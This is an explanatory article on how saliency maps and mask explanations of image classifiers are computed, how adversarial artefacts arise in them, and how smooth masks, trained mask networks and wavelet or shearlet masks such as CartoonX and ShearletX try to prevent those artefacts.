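# Adversarial artefacts in saliency maps and mask explanations of image classifiers

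## How saliency maps and masks are made, and what an adversarial artefact is

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and outputs a number for each category it has learned to recognise. A saliency map gives each pixel in the picture a number for its importance to one of those outputs. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the picture and use it to find out why a classifier went wrong. For example, in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) took a photograph of several sheep in which the network ResNet50 had also detected a cow. Their map highlighted the black sheep as the evidence for the cow, and they suspected that the training data had too few black sheep.

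Most methods for making these maps use the same derivatives that can be used to change the category a classifier assigns to a photograph by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. A map may therefore highlight patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Researchers disagree about whether to suppress such patterns, train the classifier not to rely on them, or treat them as valid evidence of how it works.

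### Scores and gradients

The classifier score is the number that the classifier gives to one class for one image. It can be either a raw score, called a logit, or a probability. A logit can be any size. A final step called softmax turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "dog" can go up just because the logit of "cat" went down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

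A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is another list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if the corresponding number increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. If an entry is 0.3, raising the corresponding number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole gradient in a single pass.

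Simonyan and colleagues justified the gradient as a measure of importance by analogy with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight in such a classifier is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. To make their map, the researchers took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The bright pixels are those that need the smallest change to affect the score the most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

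The maps do locate objects to some extent. With a colour-based segmentation step added, they located objects in a 2013 competition with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although nobody had trained the network to locate anything. But the pixels that would change the score fastest are not necessarily the ones that made the classifier decide as it did. The slides of a talk by Chang, Creager and colleagues, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, call the gradient an "instantaneous counterfactual". It concerns tiny changes in every direction, including changes that no camera would produce.

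### Other ways to make a map

The plain gradient fails where the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example: the output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline (for photographs, usually a black image), moves in a straight line to the actual image, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average for each input by the distance that input has travelled:

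attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x′ the baseline, F the output and α the fraction of the way from x′ to x. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is right. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Not all of the 2017 paper's claims about the method's uniqueness hold. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples, and they replace the original conditions with four other sets.

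*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) aims to reduce the speckle in gradient maps by adding random noise to the image, computing the map, repeating this about 50 times with fresh noise, and averaging the maps. On the network Inception v3, noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no ground truth to measure against. The averaging may also introduce noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to samples in which the added noise has pushed pixel values outside their valid range, and puts this share as high as 12.6%.

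*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses activations, the numbers that a network's internal layers compute for a given image. In the last convolutional layer, these form a coarse grid in which each cell summarises a region of the image. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score with respect to these activations to weight them. The result is a blurry patch over the relevant region, without pixel-level detail.

Another method uses no gradients and instead covers parts of the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the dog's face in a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball".

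RISE replaces the single square with thousands of random patterns. It dims random parts of the image to zero, records the score for each version, and gives every pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 patterns for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They drew each pattern on a grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image, partly because a coarse grid needs fewer samples and partly because switching pixels off one by one "may cause adversarial effects". RISE never computes a gradient, so the problem is not limited to methods that do.

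### Masks

To make a mask explanation, a computer searches for which parts of the image to cover. The mask is a map of values from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps a pixel, 0 deletes it by replacing it with a fill, and values in between blend the pixel with the fill. The fill can be a constant colour, noise, a blurred copy of the image, or content from a generative model. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) sets up two versions of the search. The deletion version looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier score collapse, while the preservation version looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is deleted.

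In both cases the computer minimises the sum of two terms, one for the size of the region and one for the score, by following the gradient for a few hundred small steps (300 in their experiments). Neither term requires the region to look like part of an object. The next section describes extra terms intended to add this requirement.

Generative models also make it possible to change an image without editing its pixels directly. Such a model builds each image from a point in its latent space, which has far fewer coordinates than the image has pixels. A small move in that space might make a face older or a bird's beak longer, changing thousands of pixels together. Chang and colleagues call parts of images "a blunt tool for explanation" and ask whether higher-level variables like these would give better answers. A later section covers such explanations.

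### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no relevant change, yet the classifier's answer changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. Using this method, they got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to classify a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches.

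Random noise harms a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, the search brought accuracy down to 0% with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The adversarial patterns also partly transferred to another network. When Szegedy and colleagues fed a small network the adversarial digits they had built against a larger one, it misclassified 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused it no errors.

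Why so small a change can have so large an effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, and the explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take the 150,528 inputs of the colour photograph above, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is 1/255, far too little to see. Now raise every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these moves adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. But there are 150,528 of them and they all push in the same direction, so the score goes up by

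150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

In a two-class classifier with the usual conversion to probabilities, a shift of that size is enough to raise a class's probability from 5% to 95%. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each step, the pushes would have mostly cancelled, and the typical shift would have been about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. This is why random noise of the same size is harmless. Large images are especially vulnerable to a change in the worst direction because its effect grows with the number of inputs, while its visible size stays at 1/255.

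Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. They compute the gradient once (of the training error, in their version), keep only the sign of each entry, and move every input value one small step in the direction of its sign. A step the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to change the classification that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. The saliency map of 2013 also starts from a gradient, but it keeps the size of each entry instead of the sign.

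In the worked case every weight has the same size, so the gradient map is a uniform grey. The map is also the same for every photograph, because the gradient of a linear classifier does not depend on the image. Fong and Vedaldi raised this point against reading the gradient as saliency. The map describes the classifier accurately but is useless for explaining why this photograph got this score.

If positive and negative weights sat side by side, the pattern of steps in the worked case would look like fine static. Such content is called high frequency because it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Low-frequency content, such as a clear sky or the broad shading of a face, changes slowly over large areas. Blurring an image removes the high frequencies and leaves the low ones, and several of the remedies in later sections amount to some form of blurring.

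### Two things called artefacts

An adversarial artefact is a pattern in an explanation that changes the classifier's score the way an adversarial example does, without matching anything a person would call a feature of the object. The literature uses "artefact" for two different problems.

One kind of adversarial artefact arises when a mask creates evidence instead of removing it. Applying a mask edits the image, and the edit can add edges, dots or textures. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that added structured swirls along the rim of a cup instead of hiding the cup, after which GoogLeNet no longer recognised it. In another picture, the mask left the object, a pole, visible and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. The score fell in both cases, so both masks met the objective of the search.

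A mask can do this with very little editing. If a pixel value differs from the fill by 0.2, deleting 2% of it moves it by about 1/255, the step in the worked case. A mask can only move pixels towards the fill, so it has less freedom than an attacker, but it still has plenty of freedom when it sets a separate value for each of 50,176 pixels. Even an ordinary cut-out can add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon.

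The other problem is noise in the gradient, which arises without any editing. The map is speckled, with bright pixels in places where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative for a single pixel while moving between two images that people could not tell apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivative varied widely relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They conjectured that much of the speckle is meaningless local fluctuation, but allowed that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. They also observed that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and noted that the makers of adversarial examples had already exploited this. They capped those values at the 99th percentile for display, because otherwise the map could be almost entirely black.

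Masks and speckle in gradient maps need different evidence. A mask comes with an edited image, so one can inspect the edit and measure its effect on the score. Speckle only indicates how tiny changes to the image would affect the score, and this may not hold for another image that looks identical.

A saliency map for a photograph of a boat might highlight a patch of seemingly empty sky. The patch might contain a feature associated with boats, such as a faint mast or a haze typical of harbours. The classifier might instead be responding to a texture there that no person would connect with boats. Or the highlight might result from the method's fill, its baseline or the point at which it took the gradient, and another method would not highlight the patch. The dispute over adversarial artefacts is about how to tell these cases apart, and whether an explanation should include the second.

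### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the classifier depends on. They objected to comparing the map with an outline of the object drawn by a person, because this measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct map will highlight the road and so match the outline less well. They proposed two scores that need no human judgement.

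To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image in the order given by the map, most important first, and records the probability of the class after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, one starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in the same order, and again takes the area under the curve. In this case a high score is good. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, the large photograph collection that most of these networks were trained on, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

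These margins are modest, and the deletion comparison somewhat favours RISE, which makes its maps by setting pixels to zero, just as the deletion score does. The choice of fill also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion because it avoids sharp artificial edges. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But a map that put first the pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's prediction would get an excellent deletion score even if those pixels had nothing to do with the object, so an adversarial artefact can score very well on this test.

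Sundararajan and colleagues had noticed this difficulty a year earlier. An image with scattered pixels missing lies off the image manifold, the small part of all possible pixel arrays that looks like real images, and the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like it. They reported that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of the altered data from faults of the model and faults of the explanation method, so they turned to axioms. Axioms have not settled the matter. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them rely on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the image with. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction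 was below 0.5.

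## The case for smooth masks

One response to adversarial artefacts is to attribute them to the search that produces the mask. A classifier that does well on photographs will still go wrong on some strange arrangements of pixels, and an optimisation that can set every pixel of a mask separately is likely to find one. If that is the whole problem, the classifier doesn't need to change, and it is enough to allow only masks too simple to contain such an arrangement. Fong and Vedaldi proposed this in 2017, and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still includes the 2017 objective, including its smoothness penalty.

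### Two games and three fills

Fong and Vedaldi call the two versions of their search the deletion game and the preservation game. Let x be the image, m the mask, Φ(x; m) the image after masking, and f_c the classifier score for class c, which in their experiments is a probability. In the deletion game, the computer looks for the mask that minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m))

The first term adds up how much of each pixel the mask deletes. The number λ sets the weight of this term against the score. In the preservation game, the computer minimises

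λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m))

Here the first term adds up what the mask keeps, and the minus sign favours masks that leave the score high.

The two games can give very different masks for the same photograph. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) played both on a picture of seals. The preservation mask kept a fragment of one animal, including part of its face with the whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the fragment, yet the classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed a seal. The deletion mask was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal.

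Both games also depend on the fill, for which Fong and Vedaldi used an average colour, noise or blur. With colour or noise, each new pixel is m times the old value plus (1 − m) times the fill. With blur, the mask instead sets how strongly each pixel is blurred, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

In this form, the deletion game produced the two failures on GoogLeNet described earlier. The swirls along the rim of the espresso cup reduced the probability of "espresso" from 0.9964 to 0.0000. Fong and Vedaldi report that the marks in the sky reduced the probability of "maypole" from 0.9568 to 0.0000. The maypole mask used only a constant colour fill. The espresso mask had to work with all three fills jointly, so using several fills did not prevent the swirls.

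Fong and Vedaldi attribute these artefacts to classifiers' training on natural photographs, and say that images containing them almost never occur in ordinary use. They grant that artefacts are informative about the network, but they wanted to describe its behaviour under normal conditions. They also observed that colour and noise produce artefacts more easily than blur does, because they allow sharp contrasts. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, say that optimising a mask is much like optimising an adversarial example, apart from the smoothness penalty.

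### An example with eight pixels

A single row of eight pixels is enough to show why smoothness should help. Every pixel has the value 0.5, so the row is an even grey, and the fill is 0, which is black. The classifier is a stripe detector that adds the first pixel, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. For the grey row the sum is 0, which is correct because there are no stripes. Now take two masks that each delete a tenth of four pixels:

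| Mask | Amount deleted | Score | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The alternating mask turns the grey row into faint stripes of 0.5, 0.45, 0.5, 0.45 and so on, which the detector scores at 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.45 = 0.2. The mask has created evidence that was not in the picture. If the mask starts with 0.9 instead of 1, the score is −0.2, which is even better for a deletion search. The other mask only slightly darkens the right half of the row, and the score stays at 0.

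Both masks delete the same amount, so a penalty on the deleted area is the same for both. Total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values, is higher for the alternating mask, which has seven steps of 0.1 while the other has one.

### The remedy in full

Fong and Vedaldi added a total-variation penalty and two further restrictions. They store the mask as a grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold in each direction to cover the 224 by 224 pixels of the image. The optimisation then sets 784 numbers instead of 50,176, and each number applies to a block about as wide as the example's eight-pixel row. If all eight pixels share one mask value, the stripe detector gives 0 whatever that value is.

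They also jitter the mask by a random 0 to 3 pixels, reasoning that a good explanation should not depend on the exact details of one mask. Moving the alternating mask by one pixel changes its score from 0.2 to −0.2, so its effect averages to zero over many shifts. A mask that covers a whole object keeps most of its effect when shifted this little.

With these changes, the quantity to minimise in the deletion game becomes

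λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x(· − τ); m))]

The middle term sums the differences between each mask value and its neighbours, after raising each difference to the power β. The last term is the average score over random shifts τ. Fong and Vedaldi set λ₁ to 0.0001, λ₂ to 0.01 and β to 3. They used blur as the fill and smoothed the enlarged mask once more with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The search starts from the smallest centred circle that achieves 99% of the drop in score caused by blurring the whole image.

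It is not obvious which of these ingredients prevents the artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi report the same λ₁, λ₂ and β for the maypole failure as for their final settings, so the total-variation penalty at that strength did not prevent the marks in the sky. The maypole search clearly differed in its fill, which was a constant colour, and in its target, since it lowered the scores of the top five classes together.

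The power of 3 also makes the penalty weak against faint patterns. In the eight-pixel example, each step of 0.1 contributes 0.001 once cubed, so seven steps multiplied by λ₂ add only 0.00007, far less than a change of 0.2 in the score. The penalty is much stronger against large jumps, since a step from 0 to 1 contributes 1 before weighting. The coarse grid and the blur fill therefore probably do more to prevent fine ripples than total variation, which gets most of the credit. Total variation still helps keep a mask connected. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), which trains a network to draw masks, a penalty on area alone often left scattered specks, and adding total variation gave connected regions.

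Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their final masks still relied on delicate patterns. They blurred each mask further, rounded every value to 0 or 1, and applied the result to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with each of the three fills. An adversarial pattern should stop working after these changes, especially with a fill that wasn't used to create it. The scores fell quickly with all three fills.

They also replaced masks with plain blurred rectangles, which have no fine pattern. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask had covered a spoon. A blurred rectangle over the spoon lowered the probability from 0.610 to 0.015, while one over the jar of sauce lowered it only to 0.351. In a picture of a pickup truck, a rectangle placed according to the mask lowered the probability from 0.717 to 0.018. A rectangle over the rear bumper, which another saliency method had highlighted, raised it to 0.850.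 These are two chosen pictures, but in both the effect is explained by the mask's location rather than its texture.

### Masks from a trained network

Dabkowski and Gal found the same problem at the same time. In their example, a mask changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat. They describe such artefacts as one case of a more general difficulty, that any way of removing evidence also introduces new evidence. If the removed region is filled with green, the classifier may treat it as grass and raise the score of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes.

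Blur makes fine artefacts harder to create, but it removes little from a picture that consists mainly of low frequencies, such as a seashore or mountains. Dabkowski and Gal therefore drew a new fill every time they applied a mask. Half of the time it was a strongly blurred copy of the image, and otherwise a random colour with noise. They considered even this insufficient and kept a smoothness penalty. Their objective for a mask M on an image X is

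λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X; M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X; 1 − M))^λ₄

TV is the total variation, computed here with squared differences, and AV is the average mask value. The third term is small when the kept region is enough for the classifier to recognise the class, and the fourth is small when the remainder is not. The same mask must therefore succeed at both preservation and deletion. The values for ImageNet were λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

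Dabkowski and Gal's larger change was to train a second network to produce masks, instead of searching for a mask for each image separately. They argued that a separate search overfits to the one image, so keeping artefacts out requires a heavy smoothness penalty, which makes the masks blurry and imprecise. Their network, trained on 250,000 images, produces a mask in a single pass and processes more than a hundred images per second. They admitted that it could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks too, but argued that this is hard in practice because the network's structure favours some patterns over others.

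During training, the network receives an image and the name of a class, but at first it masked the dominant object whatever the name. The researchers therefore gave it a false class 30% of the time and penalised any mask it produced in response. A network of this kind evidently learns easily to outline objects, and an outline does not necessarily explain the classifier.

To measure the results without letting a mask add evidence, Dabkowski and Gal proposed the saliency metric. One draws the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, cuts it out, stretches it to the classifier's input size and records the probability p of the class. With a as the rectangle's share of the image area, the metric is

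s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better. A rectangle that covers a quarter of the image and gets a probability of 0.9 from the classifier scores −1.28, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.11. On GoogLeNet, the trained network averaged 0.318, compared with 0.451 for the gradient and 0.415 for the excitation backprop method. Rectangles that people drew around the objects scored 0.284.

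Cropping is a sensible precaution because the crop contains only real pixels, so a mask cannot add a pattern to it. But the rectangle also includes everything between the highlighted pixels, so the metric cannot show whether the mask highlighted the right pixels within it. Dabkowski and Gal also did not give a figure for Fong and Vedaldi's masks on this metric. They compared the two methods on localisation, which tests whether a box around the mask matches a box drawn by a person. The trained network had an error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks.

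### Setting the area in advance

The penalty weights were also a problem. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) pointed out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the score, area and smoothness of a mask have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare those masks.

The supplementary materials to that paper compare the 2017 masks with the new ones on the first 60 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each of the old masks was a single connected patch, even when an image contained several objects of the same class. Some missed the object entirely or had an unnatural speckle. The comparison used different networks, GoogLeNet for the old masks and VGG16 for the new, but two of the three researchers had devised the old method, and they were reporting that the 2017 remedy did not always work. The researchers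 suspected that the instability came partly from the trade-off between the penalties.

The replacement method fixes the area first. It finds the highest-scoring smooth mask that keeps, say, 10% of the image, then repeats the search for other areas between 5% and 80%. The explanation is the smallest mask whose score reaches that of the untouched image. To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a sorted list of zeros and ones that has the right number of ones. It penalises any difference as heavily as the arithmetic allows, so the exact weight hardly matters.

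Fong and colleagues build a smooth mask by placing a smooth bump at every point of a coarse grid, scaling each bump by the grid value there, and giving each pixel the height of whichever bump is tallest at that pixel. A grid value of 1 stays 1 in the mask, whereas ordinary blurring would turn an isolated 1 into a low hump and leave no pixel fully visible. They also prove that the mask can never be steeper than the bumps themselves.

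If the bumps fall by at most 0.05 per pixel, neighbouring mask values differ by at most 0.05. In the eight-pixel example, this bound alone would still allow a false score of 0.1. The coarse grid prevents this, because bumps several pixels apart cannot form stripes one pixel wide.

These masks did reasonably well in the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside the object. Like localisation, it measures agreement with people. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with VGG16, the masks scored 88.0%, against 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet50 they scored 88.9%, behind Grad-CAM at 90.4%.

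Fong and colleagues ran two other checks that concern the classifier directly, but neither would expose an adversarial artefact. The masks changed when they randomised the network's weights, but an adversarial pattern also depends on the weights. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the permitted area grew towards the chosen size, which they interpreted as a sign that evidence accumulates steadily. But a larger area also gives the optimisation more of the image to use, so scores would tend to rise with or without artefacts.

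### Which parts make a difference

By 2020, methods for producing masks had accumulated many additions. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested these one at a time in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. Their mask-producing network has only two convolutional layers and takes the activations of a ResNet-50 classifier as input. They chose between designs by localisation error on 50,000 images set aside for the purpose.

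With a fixed classifier, the best network trained on both the deletion and preservation games had an error of 35.7%, compared with 39.7% for deletion alone and 39.8% for preservation alone. The best target for deletion was to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, rather than to lower the score of one class. The choice of activations mattered even more. Networks that received only the classifier's earliest and finest layer had an error of 48.2%, while those that received only its last two layers had an error of 36.1%. The last layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so the information that produced good maps was already coarse, as supporters of smooth masks would expect. Neither generated fill nor strictly black-and-white masks improved localisation much.

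The other large gain came from changing the classifier. Phang and colleagues kept training it on masked images, saved a pool of 30 versions, and trained the mask network against the pool, following a method by Zolna and colleagues. A pattern that fools one version may not fool another. This reduced the localisation error on the official validation images from 39.7% with a fixed classifier to 35.8%.

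Using the pool instead of a fixed classifier also seems to have reduced the need for smoothing. For networks trained on deletion alone, the best total-variation weights found in the search were 0.01 and 0.05 with a fixed classifier, but 0 and 0.001 with the pool. For the recommended combination of both games, the best weight was 0.001 in both cases.

Masks trained against a pool of classifiers have a lower localisation error, but that does not make them better explanations. Phang and colleagues note that such masks show what any classifier of that type could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a particular one. To explain why a particular classifier gave its answer, the relevant masks are those trained against that classifier alone, despite their higher localisation error.

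Their results also cast doubt on the measures. With ten training pictures per class, the mask network had an error of 38.5%, only 2.7 points worse than after full training, and Phang and colleagues concluded that researchers should reconsider how they evaluate such maps. A fixed box over the middle half of every image explains nothing about a classifier's decisions, because it is the same for every classifier. Yet it scored −0.09 on the saliency metric, better than the 0.04 of their mask network with a fixed classifier and its last two layers.

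### Smooth masks for the wrong class

A more direct test is to request a mask for a class that the classifier has ruled out. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) borrow two terms from logic, calling a method complete if it can justify the classifier's answer and sound if it cannot justify any other. Deletion and insertion scores for the predicted class test only completeness.

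They then used a total-variation penalty to produce masks for small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The classifier gave one picture of a ship a probability of at most 0.00001 for "cat". When they revealed its pixels in the order of the "cat" mask and left the rest grey, the probability of "cat" averaged about 0.18. For a picture of a bird and the class "frog", the average was 0.71. Every visible pixel came from the original photograph. The evidence for the false class lay partly in which pixels were missing, much as an oval cut-out can suggest a balloon.

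Gupta and colleagues found in experiments that both the total-variation penalty and enlarging a coarse mask improved soundness, and they proved that the penalty helps even for a simple linear classifier. This is a better reason to smooth masks than making them look natural to people. But smoothing only reduces the problem, since a smooth outline can still be misleading.

### What smoothness costs

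The restriction that keeps false patterns out of a mask also keeps it from following real ones. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method failed to produce useful maps for very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties on area and total variation. Their total variation penalty raises the differences between neighbouring mask values to the power of 3, which favours gradual edges and adds to the blur. A sudden step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add 0.01 in total.

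The 2019 masks have crisper boundaries but still cannot follow fine detail. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), which proposes a sharper alternative, ShearletX, calls the 2019 masks "extremely smooth". Simply raising the resolution brings the artefacts back. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), adversarial masks are an especially severe problem at high resolution and had been one of the main obstacles to finer masks.

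In some applications the evidence itself consists of fine detail. *SSplain* (2025) explains classifiers that diagnose retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from photographs of the retina, where the relevant features are thin blood vessels. The method therefore limits how much of the image a mask may highlight and uses total variation to keep the pieces of a vessel connected. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) describes a general trade-off in blurring random masks. Blurring changes neighbouring pixels together, so a whole local pattern is more likely to disappear and its importance to be detected, but the resulting explanation is less correct. The paper recommends blurring only for inputs with very many dimensions, such as high-resolution images.

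Smoothness also restricts only what the mask can add. If the photograph already contains a fine pattern that affects the classifier, a smooth mask can cover it without revealing what it is. Fong and Vedaldi came close to testing this when they computed masks for adversarial images. The masks looked abnormal, and a separate classifier using only the masks could distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial images restored the classifier's original answer in 40.64% of cases. So patterns that no person could see affected the masks. But each mask was still a soft patch over part of a picture, and a viewer would naturally assume that the classifier had used the object under it.

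The same ambiguity applies to ordinary photographs. A smooth mask over a boat's rigging also covers the sky between the ropes, so the score falls whether the classifier was using the ropes or some texture in the sky beside them.

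## The case for sharper masks and for generated fill

A pixel mask can only keep or delete everything at a location. Where a rope and a faint texture in the sky overlap, both contribute to the same pixel values, so even an unsmoothed mask cannot keep one and delete the other. Some researchers therefore represent the image as a sum of patterns and mask the patterns. Others still mask pixels but fill the deleted regions with content that looks like part of a real photograph.

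### Masking patterns instead of pixels

Two neighbouring pixels with the values 0.6 and 0.4 have an average of 0.5. The first is 0.1 above the average and the second is 0.1 below it, so the average and this difference are enough to recover both pixels. Repeating the step on the averages of neighbouring pairs, and then on the averages of those, turns a row of eight pixels into one overall average and seven differences at three scales. Each difference is the amount of a pattern, called a wavelet, that is brighter on one side and darker on the other. These are Haar wavelets, the simplest kind. Other kinds have smoother shapes, and each kind has horizontal, vertical and diagonal versions for images.

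Photographs are mostly smooth areas separated by edges, so most of the differences, or coefficients, are close to zero. A wavelet mask multiplies each coefficient by a number from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of an even grey row and a stripe detector, a wavelet mask cannot create the faint stripes that a pixel mask could, because all seven differences are zero and stay zero when multiplied.

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) introduced the first mask method of this kind, CartoonX, in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*. It searches for a mask that keeps few wavelet coefficients while the classifier's output stays close to the original. During the search, it replaces the deleted coefficients with noise that has the same mean and spread as the image's own coefficients at that scale. The result is a simplified grey picture instead of a heat map. Fine detail takes more coefficients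 than smooth areas, so detail should survive only where the classifier's output depends on it.

MobileNetV3-Small classified a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The CartoonX picture appears to show him holding a baby, which suggests that the network associated his pose with babies and babies with diapers. Other CartoonX pictures made no sense to people. Kolek and colleagues counted these as failures, but said they couldn't rule out that the network had used grounds people cannot interpret.

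### ShearletX

CartoonX often leaves blurry areas that are hard to read, and the wavelets it uses describe slanted or curved edges inefficiently. Kolek and colleagues addressed both problems with shearlets in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. A wavelet covers a roughly square patch, while a shearlet is long and thin and is tilted by a shearing operation. A shearlet with a width of 1/16 has a length of 1/4, the square root of 1/16, so it can follow a stretch of edge that would take four square patches of the same width.

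Let S be the shearlet transform, S⁻¹ its inverse, m the mask, u the noise and f_c the class probability. ShearletX looks for the mask that maximises

E_u[f_c(S⁻¹(m·S(x) + (1 − m)·u))] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖S⁻¹(m·S(x))‖₁

The first term is the average probability of the class when noise replaces the deleted coefficients. The second penalises the number of coefficients kept. The third is the spatial penalty, which turns the kept coefficients back into an image and adds up its pixel values.

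Without the spatial penalty, a single coarse coefficient can cover a large part of the picture while adding almost nothing to the loss, so CartoonX isn't pushed to remove it. With the penalty, such an area turns black unless the classification depends on it. ShearletX kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, for example, but it can distort colours that don't affect the classification. Adding the same penalty to CartoonX gives WaveletX, which removes the blur but draws edges less crisply than ShearletX.

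In a picture of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child. The classifier can evidently recognise a harp without a player. A smooth mask could not have shown this, because the child and the strings are in the same part of the picture.

### What the theorem excludes

The ShearletX paper also offers a proof that masking shearlet coefficients creates no new edges. Write WF(x) for the set of all places and directions at which an image x has an edge, and x̂ for the masked image. The theorem states that

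WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x)

The proof depends on how fast the shearlet coefficients shrink as the scale a goes to zero. They shrink slowly where a shearlet lines up with an edge, and faster than every power of a where there is no edge. Multiplying a coefficient by a number between 0 and 1 cannot slow this decay, so it cannot create an edge where there was none.

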